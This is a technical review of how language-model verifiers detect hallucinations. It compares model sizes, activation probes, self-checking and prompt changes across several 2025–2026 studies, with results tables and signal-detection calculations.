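Users can set Luna's effort level through the general interface. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* reports that at higher effort levels, Luna matched GPT-5.6 Sol, the top model of the previous generation, on an internal OpenAI test that counts factual mistakes in a model's own answers. In the hallucination tests, Luna took about a quarter of a second per text, which left little time for intermediate reasoning. Running Luna at high effort might give better verdicts, at a higher price.

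Sol wrote out its verdicts, though without an explanation. Based on the costs Liu and colleagues recorded, it produced about 100 output tokens per text, if both models received requests of similar length. That is enough for the verdict and perhaps a few sentences of reasoning, so Sol had a little room to work through each text, while Luna had none.

The other verifiers in the study help to separate these influences. Two of them, Cloudflare's clef and Perplexity's pplx, are decision models like Luna, and both have 27 billion parameters. Their scores nevertheless differ considerably:

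| Kind of error | clef (27B) | pplx (27B) | Difference | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | 72.1% | 78.9% | 6.8 | 77.8% | 81.6% |
| Factual fabrication | 71.2% | 79.9% | 8.6 | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Context inconsistency | 68.2% | 82.7% | 14.5 | 64.0% | 82.7% |
| Logical inconsistency | 61.3% | 73.3% | 12.0 | 67.0% | 77.1% |
| Instruction inconsistency | 64.5% | 71.1% | 6.6 | 54.2% | 78.9% |

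Two models of equal size from different developers can thus be 7 to 14 points apart, so differences in training alone could produce gaps as large as most of those between Luna and Sol. This explanation is less likely for Luna and Sol because OpenAI says it trained both with similar methods. It is still possible, though, because the company may have trained the Decisions API version of Luna further.

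On source checks, pplx matched Sol even though it also returned only a choice and its probability. Answering this way therefore does not prevent a verifier from finding claims that a source does not support, and Luna's weakness on RAGTruth must have some other cause. On logical and instruction errors, however, all five decision models trailed Sol, the best of them by 4 and 8 points respectively. Liu and colleagues point out that finding these errors requires several steps of reasoning or checking each instruction separately, which may be harder without writing anything down. Part of Sol's lead on these tasks may therefore come from how it answered rather than from its size.

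### Llama and Qwen models on real conversations

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) tested two pairs of open models: Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.3 70B, and Qwen2.5 7B with Qwen3 32B. All four are older models, released in 2024 and 2025.

Their collection, AuthenHallu, contains 800 responses from 400 real conversations between people and 25 chatbots, held between April and August 2023. The researchers kept English conversations of exactly two questions and two answers, removed toxic and duplicate ones, grouped the rest by topic and sampled each topic in proportion to its size. They left out requests for stories and computer code because the correctness of those responses is hard to judge. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 responses, or 31%. Of these, 157 conflicted with facts about the world, 85 with the user's request and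 9 with the rest of the conversation.

Each model received one question and answer, definitions of hallucination and an instruction, but no worked examples. Ren and colleagues report precision, detection rate and F1, and the other measures follow from these and the number of hallucinated responses. For example, Llama 3.1 8B caught 123 of the 251 hallucinations with a precision of 54.4%, so it must have flagged 226 responses, including 103 of the 549 sound ones.

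| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 19% | 65.1% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 16% | 65.0% | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 19% | 65.2% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65% | 17% | 73.7% | 0.64 |

The larger Llama model has almost nine times as many parameters as the smaller one but performs no better here. It flags fewer responses, so it misses 8 more hallucinations and raises 16 fewer false alarms. With only 251 hallucinated responses, though, the test cannot rule out a real difference of several points in either direction. The larger Qwen model leads the smaller one by almost 9 points, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance. But it also belongs to a later generation, and the test cannot separate the effect of size from that of newer training. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model less than half the size of Llama 3.3 70B,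 reached a balanced accuracy of 72%, which is further evidence that parameter count is a poor guide to performance across model families.

Ren and colleagues then repeated the test but also gave each model the first question and answer when it judged the second answer in a conversation. The balanced accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 65% to 59%, because its false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 43%. Llama 3.3 70B lost only 1 point and now led by 5. This gap barely showed in the F1 scores, which were 0.48 for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger. The lead of Qwen3 32B over Qwen2.5 7B changed little, from 9 points to 10. The smaller Llama model apparently judged a single exchange as well as the larger one, but the extra text made it flag too many answers.

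In a further test, the models received only hallucinated responses and had to identify the kind of hallucination in each. The larger model in each pair had a higher average F1, at 0.58 against 0.54 for Llama and 0.41 against 0.17 for Qwen. Llama 3.3 70B therefore had some advantage in classifying hallucinations, despite having none in detecting them.

Labelling errors may hide part of any gap between larger and smaller models on AuthenHallu, though random errors could not completely hide a large one. Three annotators independently labelled the first 200 conversations, and their agreement was 0.59 by Fleiss's kappa. Only one annotator labelled the other 200.

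By contrast, when claims came with a source, Seo and colleagues found a gap of 8 to 11 points of macro-F1 between the same two Llama models. Since the models were the same, the different result must come from the texts, the labels, the prompt or the measure. The source is one plausible reason. AuthenHallu's annotators judged answers on any subject, and some of the most error-prone topics were mathematics and dates, where a verifier has to work out the correct answer itself.

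### Comparisons across families

Larger models tend to do better in broader surveys of verifiers, but these surveys usually compare models that differ in more than size. The maintainers of LLM-AggreFact concluded from their leaderboard that newer and larger language models are typically better at checking claims against sources, and singled out Llama 3.1 70B as a strong open model. The models they discuss date from 2024. Larger models are often also newer, so this trend does not isolate the effect of size.

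The leaderboard also had an exception at the very top. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which Bespoke Labs trained specifically to check claims against documents, outperformed much bigger general models. It had only 7 billion parameters, although its training texts came from a very large model, Llama 3.1 405B. The maintainers attribute the result to the careful selection of training data. A team that can use a specialised verifier therefore has an alternative to paying for a larger general model.

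A comparison on legal texts also mixes size with other differences between models. In *Fact or Fiction?*, Ma (2025) gave five models a legal question, a generated answer and the sources the answer cited, and asked whether the answer contained hallucinations. Some answers contained errors inserted on purpose, and others came from a commercial research tool by Westlaw. The larger models significantly outperformed the smaller ones. The best were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and the other three were versions of Llama. The top two therefore differ from the Llama models in developer and model family as well as size, and DeepSeek-R1 also reasons at length before it answers.

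Reasoning can matter more than size. Bao and colleagues gave four OpenAI models the same short prompt on the 750 difficult summaries of FaithBench. The small reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini reached balanced accuracies of 61.2% and 58.9%, ahead of GPT-4o at 56.2% and GPT-4 Turbo at 56.0%. However, the choice of summaries probably put GPT-4o at a disadvantage. Summaries were selected based on disagreements among five detectors, including GPT-4o, so many that were easy for GPT-4o had already been excluded. The reasoning models were not among those detectors.

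FaithBench also includes results for two sizes of AlignScore, a small model trained to score how well a text agrees with its source. The base version reached 51.3% and the large version 52.0%. Both scored close to chance, and AlignScore takes no written instruction, so these results are weak evidence about prompted verifiers.

### The size gaps side by side

The table leaves out comparisons across model families. Scores are balanced accuracy, except in the row from Seo and colleagues, which uses macro-F1. Gaps are in points and are rounded.

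| Smaller and larger model | Texts | Smaller | Larger | Size gap | Differences besides size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Factual contradictions (Liu and colleagues) | 78% | 82% | +4 | Form of answer, possibly reasoning and training |
| GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Factual fabrications | 83% | 82% | −1 | Same |
| GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Conflicts with a source | 64% | 83% | +19 | Same |
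| GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Logical inconsistencies | 67% | 77% | +10 | Same |
| GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Broken instructions | 54% | 79% | +25 | Same |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | Real conversations (Ren and colleagues) | 65% | 65% | 0 | Version |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | Claims with a source, corrected labels (Seo and colleagues) | 67 | 78 | +11 | Version |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 32B | Real conversations (Ren and colleagues) | 65% | 74% | +9 | Generation |

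The larger model scored higher in six of the eight comparisons. Its lead was 4 to 11 points in four of them and up to 25 points in the other two, which come from tasks on which Luna wrongly flagged most of the texts that had no hallucinations. The models tied in one comparison, and the smaller model scored higher in the remaining one, by a margin that chance and the pooling of two collections can explain.

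The eight comparisons involve only three pairs of models, and each pair differs in more than size. The Qwen models are a generation apart, which makes them the least informative about size. Luna and Sol share a generation, but they returned their verdicts in different ways, and their parameter counts are unknown. The Llama models come closest to a test of size alone because their parameter counts are known and they otherwise differ only in version. Their scores differed by 11 points on claims with a source and by zero on real conversations.

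## When the larger model's advantage grows or disappears

The Llama results show that a larger model's advantage in detecting hallucinations on one kind of text may not hold on another. The advantage can depend on how hard the underlying question is and how capable the model that wrote the text was.

### Hard problems and capable generators

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied both influences with 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its 4,444 problems, each with one known answer, come from 12 benchmarks: eight in mathematics, one of college-level multiple-choice questions, and three that test reasoning in ordinary language. Each model attempted each problem 64 times. The study measures how well a model solves problems by its share of correct attempts, and how easy a problem is by the models' average share on that problem.

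The same 15 models also served as verifiers. Each received a problem and one attempted solution, without the correct answer, and wrote an explanation followed by a verdict. They judged eight attempts per generator and problem, half of them correct where possible. Rejecting a wrong answer counts as a detection here, and rejecting a correct one counts as a false alarm. The errors are mistakes in problem solving, so the results may not apply to every kind of hallucination.

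Zhou and colleagues found that, across all problems, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with a verifier's own success rate at solving them, but the pattern varied with difficulty. On medium problems, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, better solvers were better verifiers, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard problems, with success rates of 10% to 30%, verification in mathematics levelled off at a balanced accuracy of about 65%, and in the other two areas it barely improved. At the easier end of this range, Qwen3 32B solved roughly 60% of the mathematics problems and Qwen2.5 72B only 40%, but both verified answers with a balanced accuracy of about 70%. Qwen3 32B is the newer model and has fewer parameters, so the study's results apply to model size only where the larger model is also the more capable one.

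Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 10 points. A model that can solve a problem may still miss a subtle mistake in another model's solution.

The verifiers' written explanations suggest why verifiers make errors on hard problems. A verifier often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the one it is checking, so its own mistakes can cause false alarms. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The chance that the two bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the colour that Alice moved. Qwen2.5 3B got this right, but GPT-4o arrived at 1/5 and rejected the correct answer. On hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's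 false alarms contained a mistake of this kind, according to a second language model that reviewed its explanations.

False alarms accordingly became more common as problems got harder, while the detection rate showed no consistent trend, probably because a verifier with a wrong solution will often disagree with a different wrong answer and so reject it by luck. When there are few possible answers, a verifier that compares solutions can even do worse than chance, which is 50%. On a question with three options, a verifier that always picks a wrong one rejects every correct answer. It rejects a wrong answer only if the generator chose the other wrong option, which happens about half the time, so its balanced accuracy is (50% + 0%) / 2 = 25%. Zhou and colleagues found scores below 50% on the hardest questions in ordinary language.

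The generator's ability mainly affected the detection rate. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B. This comparison used problems that every generator had got wrong at least once, so the difference is not due to strong models failing only on harder problems. Wrong answers from weak models more often contradicted themselves, contained basic arithmetic mistakes or ended without a result.

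One problem asks how likely two people are to get an even sum if each picks one of the first six primes. Llama 3.1 8B first counted 2 plus an odd prime as odd, later counted it as even, and concluded that the sum is always even. GPT-4o overlooked the case in which both people pick 2, but its later steps were consistent, and it answered 25/36 instead of 26/36. Qwen2.5 72B caught Llama's contradiction and worked out the right answer, but accepted GPT-4o's solution.

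These effects limit how much a better verifier can help. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B by discarding the answers each model rejected and measuring how much the share of correct answers rose. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on the easiest and hardest problems, and also when stronger models generated the answers. In these cases, neither verifier raised the share by more than about 10 percentage points. The gap narrowed because GPT-4o could add little, not because Qwen2.5 7B had become a good verifier.

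The trends for difficulty and generator strength also appeared with Qwen3 235B as the verifier, with two other prompts, and with two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would solve many of the problems that counted as hard then, so the exact percentages are out of date. But a newer verifier may well have the same trouble with problems at the limit of its ability.

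### Which of these lessons apply to hallucinations

A verifier's own factual errors should matter most when it has no source to check against. If it has learned the wrong year for an event, it will flag a text that gives the right one. Without a source, a larger model should have an advantage only on facts that it has learned correctly and the smaller one has not.

Some direct evidence suggests that generator strength matters for hallucinations too. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained a detector on each of five models and tested it on text from the others. Every detector did better on text from smaller models than from larger ones. The paper suggests that larger models state correct facts which a smaller model lacks the knowledge to confirm. That would produce false alarms, whereas the capable generators in the problem-solving study mainly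 caused misses.

Supplying a source can make such errors much easier to detect. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered questions about scientists. Detectors that relied on the model's internal signals or on variation among repeated answers reached an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.73. MiniCheck, a verifier built to check claims against documents, reached 0.93 to 0.99 when given the scientists' full profiles. The difference is large, but some of it may come from the detectors' different methods rather than from the source.

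The generator's strength may also matter less for source checks. On RAGTruth, GPT-6 Sol's lead over Luna was nearly the same for texts from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as for texts from weaker models. However, none of RAGTruth's generators is recent. Some source checks also require the verifier to work something out, for example when a summary adds up figures from a table.

### Detectors that read a model's activations

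A prompted verifier has to turn the information it has extracted from a text into a verdict. Researchers can bypass this step by using the language model's activations, or hidden states, which are long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes the text. A much smaller program, often called a probe, can learn from labelled examples which patterns in these numbers accompany hallucinations. The language model stays unchanged and writes nothing.

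Model size makes little difference to some of these detectors. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) tests detectors built on seven models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their AUROC on RAGTruth ranged from 0.814 to 0.837, a spread of 2.3 points. Llama 3B beat Llama 8B by 0.3 to 0.5 points, but the paper gives no margins of error, and chance could easily produce such a small lead. On LLM-AggreFact, which the detectors were not trained on, the 8B model was ahead by 1.5 points of balanced accuracy.

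The seven scores may also be similar partly because every detector received, besides activations, some information that does not depend on the model, such as the word overlap between answer and source and the score of a separate hallucination detector. But the detectors relied mostly on features describing how the model attends to the source, so the shared information is unlikely to explain all of the similarity.

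Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, found a similarly small spread with a simpler method that uses only activations. They trained probes on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth responses and tested them on 2,700 others. AUROC rose from 0.879 with Qwen2.5 3B to 0.894 with Qwen2.5 14B.

In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) trained detectors on the probabilities that a model assigns to each token of a text, rather than on the model's activations. Macro-F1 was 0.63 with Llama 3B, 0.67 with Llama 8B and 0.66 with Llama 70B. The researchers had tuned the detector's settings on the 8B model, which probably favoured that model.

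Size helped in two other studies. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) trained detectors on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters, using each model's own answers to general knowledge questions from TriviaQA. They then tested every detector on the answers of all three models. For answers from any given model, the detector based on the 32B model was usually the best, and the smaller ones performed worst on answers from stronger models. The detectors had no source text to check the answers against, so they depended on the information stored in each model.

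*Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) uses gradients to predict whether a model will answer a question incorrectly. Gradients show how small changes to each of the model's parameters would affect a particular output. The method calculates the gradient for a question followed by a fixed reply such as "Sure", then compares it with the average gradients for questions that the model answered correctly and incorrectly. In each of three model families, AUROC rose with size, from about 0.81 for models with around 1 billion parameters to 0.86 for the largest. But the method does not use the model's answer, so it cannot check another model's text.

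The table compares the smallest and largest model of each family in these studies. Scores are AUROC, and gaps are in hundredths.

| Detector | Models | Texts | Smaller | Larger | Size gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Llama 3 3B, 8B | RAGTruth | 0.822 | 0.819 | −0.3 |
| Singh and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 7B | RAGTruth | 0.825 | 0.834 | +0.9 |
| Singh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 9B | RAGTruth | 0.814 | 0.836 | +2.2 |
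| Rathmayr and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B, 14B | RAGTruth | 0.879 | 0.894 | +1.5 |
| Mrykhin and Malykh, plain probe | Qwen3 0.6B, 32B | Own answers, general knowledge | 0.766 | 0.755 | −1.1 |
| Mrykhin and Malykh, extra inputs | Qwen3 0.6B, 32B | Own answers, general knowledge | 0.793 | 0.868 | +7.5 |
| Mrykhin and Malykh, plain probe | Qwen3 0.6B, 32B | Own answers, school mathematics | 0.821 | 0.704 | −11.7 |
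| Mrykhin and Malykh, plain probe | Qwen3 0.6B, 32B | Own answers, medicine | 0.514 | 0.737 | +22.3 |
| Kamat and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B, 12B | Own answers, general knowledge | 0.81 | 0.86 | +5 |

The gaps on RAGTruth, where all the models read the same texts, are small. The other rows are harder to interpret because each model was tested on its own answers. A larger model makes fewer mistakes, and those that remain may be harder to detect, which could hide its advantage or even reverse it.

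The gap also changed with the method of reading the activations. Mrykhin and Malykh let some detectors learn a few extra inputs that the language model reads along with the text. On general knowledge questions, this raised the smallest model's score by 3 points and the largest model's by 11. The plain probe had apparently missed much of the useful information in the larger model.

### Information that small models hold but may not use

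If small models already contain most of the information that a source check needs, part of a larger model's lead must come from using that information better when prompted. The most direct evidence comes from Rathmayr and colleagues, who asked the same four models whether any part of a response lacked support in the source and scored each response by the probability of the answer "Yes". Within the Qwen2.5 family, AUROC rose from 0.661 for the 3B model to 0.728 for the 14B model, a gap of 6.7 points. With a probe, the gap was only 1.5 points, and probing the smallest model worked far better than prompting the largest.

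Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar contrast on solutions to mathematics and science problems. Classifiers that used the hidden states of small models predicted quality ratings much better than the same models did when prompted. But DeepSeek-V3 supplied those ratings, so the result shows agreement with a stronger model rather than with human labels.

The RAGTruth comparison calls for caution because the probes learned from 15,090 labelled responses, while the prompted models received none. A probe can learn what RAGTruth's annotators tended to mark and which kinds of response in the collection usually contain errors. On the question-answering part, for example, response length alone gives an AUROC of 0.71. The prompted models also could not reason before answering, and the researchers report results for only one prompt. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.418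 with that prompt, worse than guessing, but did clearly better than chance with the prompt that Ren and colleagues used on real conversations. The comparison therefore probably understates what prompting can achieve.

Probes also transfer poorly to unfamiliar data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) therefore recommends training a detector on one collection and testing it on another. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained plain probes on two of their three collections and tested them on the third, AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.57. The collections cover general knowledge, mathematics and medicine, which have less in common than two sets of source checks would. Still, the result suggests that a probe's high score partly reflects its training data, rather than a general ability to recognise falsehoods that goes unused when the model is prompted.

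Small models plausibly hold more of the information needed for source checks than their verdicts show, but the evidence does not establish how much more. A team with thousands of labelled texts could train a probe on a small open model and compare it with the larger verifier on new texts. This works even if a closed model generated the texts, because the small model only has to read the finished text.

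### Models that check their own outputs

One of the team's two candidate verifiers may also be the model that writes the texts. A model that misreads a question when answering it is likely to misread it again when checking the answer. In a medical imaging example from *PROVE* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), three of four models answered "right" when asked which side of a brain was abnormal. The abnormality was on the patient's left, which by convention appears on the right of the scan. When the researchers sampled new answers, the models repeated the mistake.

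The researchers collected 8,048 answers to questions about medical images from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B, and used each model in turn as the verifier. Their method, PROVE, combines the results of several verifier tasks into a risk score instead of relying on a single verdict. The tasks include answering a rephrased question and describing the image without reference to the answer.

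| Verifier | AUROC on its own answers | AUROC on all four models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.801 | 0.821 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.645 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.642 | 0.712 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.648 | 0.689 |

Every model scored 2 to 9 points lower on its own answers than on the full set. The full set includes the model's own answers, so the gap between its scores on its own answers and on other models' answers is probably larger. The evidence is weakest for GPT-5.4, which scored 0.799 on Gemini's answers, no better than on its own.

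Using a strong verifier mattered more than using a different model from the one that wrote the answer. GPT-5.4 was the best verifier for every model's answers, including its own. When it checked the other three models' answers in place of the models themselves, AUROC rose by 15 to 20 points, but that increase combines the benefit of a second model with GPT-5.4's greater ability. The disadvantage of self-checking also depended on the method. With SelfCheck, which looks for disagreement among repeated answers, Claude and Qwen each scored higher on their own answers than GPT-5.4 did on those answers.

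The Qwen3 probes showed the opposite pattern and generally did best on answers from the model they were built on. They had learned from labelled examples of that model's answers, an advantage that a prompted verifier lacks. If the team's larger model also writes the texts, tests on other models' texts may overstate its lead as a verifier, because in use only the larger model would be checking its own texts.

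## Results when only the prompt changes

Rewriting a prompt can change a verifier's results as much as switching to another model. The table lists six parts of a prompt that a team can change without changing the model.

| Part of the prompt | Sample wording | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a hallucination | "Flag every statement missing from the source, including true ones." | A broader definition raises both detection and false alarms |
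| Strictness | "If you have any doubt, flag the text." | Raises both |
| Reasoning first | "Compare each name and number with the source before you decide." | Often raises detection with few or no extra false alarms |
| Splitting into claims | "List the separate claims, then check them one by one." | Raises detection, but also false alarms on long texts |
| Annotated examples | "Here are four earlier summaries of this report with their errors marked." | Good examples raise detection with few extra false alarms |
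| Form of the answer | "For each sentence, quote the passage that supports it, or write NONE." | Varies with the model and the task |

### More flags or better judgement

A new prompt, like a new model, can raise the detection rate by improving the verifier's judgement or by making it flag more outputs. *trajectory-judge* (2026) shows that a verifier can flag many errors without recognising them. A model judged the work of AI agents from their final replies. In 200 faulty runs, the reply was identical to that of a fault-free version, so the model had no way to see the fault. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault, and it flagged the fault-free versions just as often.

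The same thing happens with hallucinations. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a verifier with no source found 61% of the marked errors in RAGTruth answers. A control condition that still withheld the true source raised this to 76%, but it also raised false flags per sound answer from 12.4 to 20.9. With the true source, the verifier found 92% of the errors and raised 7.5 false flags per sound answer.

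Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates the two effects. It treats a verifier as giving every text a suspicion score and flagging the texts above a threshold. Suppose the scores of sound texts and of hallucinated texts form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(D) − z(F)

where D is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate and z(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard bell curve lies. The position of the threshold is

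c = −½ × [z(D) + z(F)]

A prompt that only makes the verifier stricter lowers c and leaves d′ unchanged. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies these formulas to models' refusals of harmful requests and finds that system prompts mostly move the threshold. Because z is infinite for a rate of 0% or 100%, the study adds 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each total.

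The invented prompts below show the difference. The last two columns assume the bell curves.

| Prompt | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Detection at 10% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 10% | 75% | 60% | 0.86 |
| Stricter | 90% | 40% | 75% | 60% | 0.86 |
| Better | 75% | 10% | 82.5% | 75% | 0.92 |

The verifier catches far more hallucinations with the stricter prompt than with the original, but lowering the cut-off for the original prompt would have the same effect. Only the better prompt improves the verifier's ability to tell hallucinations from accurate text.

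A team whose verifier returns probabilities can compare prompts without assuming bell curves. It can calculate AUROC for each prompt, or set each prompt's cut-off on development texts so that the false-alarm rates match, then compare detection rates on the test texts. If the verifier returns only fixed verdicts, each prompt yields one detection rate and one false-alarm rate, and d′ gives a rough comparison. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that two models with the same AUROC can still have very different thresholds.

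Balanced accuracy cannot separate the two effects, because it changes with the threshold. If the original prompt's threshold were so lenient that the verifier caught only 10% of hallucinations, with 0.2% false alarms, balanced accuracy would be 55%. The best threshold on the same curve gives 78%. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) found a similar effect in verifiers of step-by-step reasoning. Adding a record of an earlier audit and repair to the prompt made the models more lenient, which helped because they had been flagging too much. Balanced accuracy rose in all 15 combinations tested, but there was no detectable gain in d′ in any of them. For one model, the detection rate fell from 96.9% to 95.7% while the false-alarm rate fell by 6.5 points.

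Many prompts do both at once. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave 14 model configurations a passage from a court opinion and the page it cited, and asked whether the page supported the passage. In the hardest items, Verma had changed only the page number, so the cited page came from the right case but usually dealt with something else. Models often accepted these pages because the topic matched. A revised prompt told them to look for quoted words on the page and to require support for the specific claim, and it included an example of a wrong page from the right case. The table shows the effect on four models. The d′ values are approximate because false alarms were counted across all valid citations, but detections only across citations with wrong page numbers.

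| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38% → 66% | 11% → 23% | 64% → 72% | 0.92 → 1.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% → 52% | 4% → 5% | 66% → 73% | 1.39 → 1.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% → 58% | 13% → 19% | 68% → 69% | 1.08 → 1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% → 78% | 12% → 36% | 74% → 71% | 1.41 → 1.12 |

For most models, the revised prompt improved judgement somewhat as well as lowering the threshold for flagging hallucinations. d′ rose in 12 configurations, all except Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Verma's conclusion that the prompt made the models more sceptical but not more selective describes Claude Sonnet 4 well, while Gemini 2.5 Flash became worse at distinguishing hallucinations.

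### Definition and strictness

A change of definition affects whole classes of text. When Valjakka and colleagues replaced their strict definition with the factual one, which matched the annotators' definition, GPT-5.4's d′ rose from about 1.6 to 2.2. The new definition therefore changed which texts the model rated as suspicious, in addition to making it more lenient.

Telling a model to be strict or lenient has a cruder effect. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) had four models label items as safe or unsafe under strict and lenient instructions. Switching to the lenient instructions changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, depending on the model, and at least 99% of the changes went from unsafe to safe. Verdicts on ambiguous items changed more often, but 30% to 68% of the verdicts on clear items changed too. If hallucination verifiers react as strongly, a team that wants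 slightly fewer false alarms would do better to adjust a numerical cut-off than to ask for leniency in the prompt.

### Reasoning before the verdict

George and Stuhlmüller (2023), of the research-tool company Elicit, made an early comparison of prompts in *Factored Verification*. They tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on summaries from HaluEval. Each item has a document and two summaries, one of which contains a subtle hallucination, so guessing is right 50% of the time. A summary counted as hallucinated if it contained a claim that the document did not support, even if the claim was true.

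| Prompt | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt with worked examples | 58.5% | 30.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 61.2% | 75.5% |
| All claims listed and checked in one reply | 63.3% | Not reported |
| Each claim checked separately | 71.2% | 76.2% |

ChatGPT's first two scores come from the HaluEval paper. GPT-4's 30.9% is so far below chance that its verdicts must have been systematically wrong or often unusable. George and Stuhlmüller reran the original prompt with ChatGPT and got 59.9%, close to the published figure, which suggests their code was not at fault. They suspect that quirks of the prompt caused GPT-4's low score, so most of its 45-point gain from reasoning probably reflects a bad starting prompt. ChatGPT gained less than 3 points from reasoning.

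Newer models also show gains of different sizes. In the legal test, Verma ran GPT-5.4 on the same prompt with reasoning switched off and then at high effort. On court opinions, the detection rate for wrong page numbers rose from 49% to 60%, while the false-alarm rate fell from 16% to 13%. On legal briefs, detection rose from 64% to 82% and false alarms stayed at about 14%. Because detection rose without more false alarms, the model was better at distinguishing wrong page numbers from correct ones, and wasn't just flagging more of them.

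Reasoning made almost no difference in *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models judge tool calls, the requests that AI agents send to other software. The verifiers had to decide whether an agent had chosen the right tools, supplied the right kinds of input, put the calls in the right order and covered the user's request. *AgentJudgeBench* measured how closely their scores matched those of a fixed set of rules. Switching on reasoning in the model QwQ-32B changed the match by no more than 0.3 points in any of 24 comparisons. Errors in tool calls are not hallucinations in the sense used here, and comparing a list of calls with a list of tools may require less reasoning than finding a false statement in a long text.

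### Splitting the text into claims

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the usual argument for checking claims separately, which is that correct content around an isolated error can hide it. Factored Verification works in four steps:

1. A model splits the summary into claims.
2. For each claim, a model estimates the probability that the source supports it. GPT-4 supplied this as the probability of the answer "Yes", while ChatGPT gave a plain yes or no, which counted as 1 or 0.
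3. The program multiplies the probabilities.
4. If the product is too low, the summary counts as hallucinated.

ChatGPT reached only 63.3% when it listed and checked all the claims in one reply, so most of its gain came from checking each claim in a separate request. GPT-4 already did well with step-by-step reasoning, and claim-by-claim checking added just 0.7 points. With 4,000 items, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

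Multiplying the claims' probabilities treats the claims as independent and penalises long texts. Ten claims with a probability of 0.95 each give a product of only 0.60. Long texts are also penalised when the verifier returns plain verdicts and one flagged claim is enough to flag the text. Suppose the verifier wrongly flags 3% of sound claims and catches 80% of hallucinated ones. The false-alarm rate is then 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%, for a sound text of ten claims, and 60% for one of 30. If one of ten claims is hallucinated, the detection rate is 1 − 0.2 × 0.97⁹, or 85%. Splitting a text into claims therefore works only if the verifier rarely flags sound ones. George and Stuhlmüller inspected about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts on claims from summaries of scientific papers. They agreed with every "supported" verdict but with only 66% of the "unsupported" ones.

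Later studies have found smaller and less consistent benefits from splitting summaries into claims. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Tamber, Bao and colleagues ran seven specialised detectors on whole summaries and again on claims that Llama 3.3 70B had extracted from them. These detectors take no written instructions, so splitting was the only change. It raised the balanced accuracy of all seven by 4 to 14 points on FaithBench, the collection of difficult summaries, but lowered the balanced accuracy of five on AggreFact, which has summaries from older models. FaithBench probably exaggerates the benefit, because its creators used whole-summary verdicts from two of the seven detectors to select its articles. *FaithLens* (2025) reports some improvement from splitting, at two to four times the time and cost.

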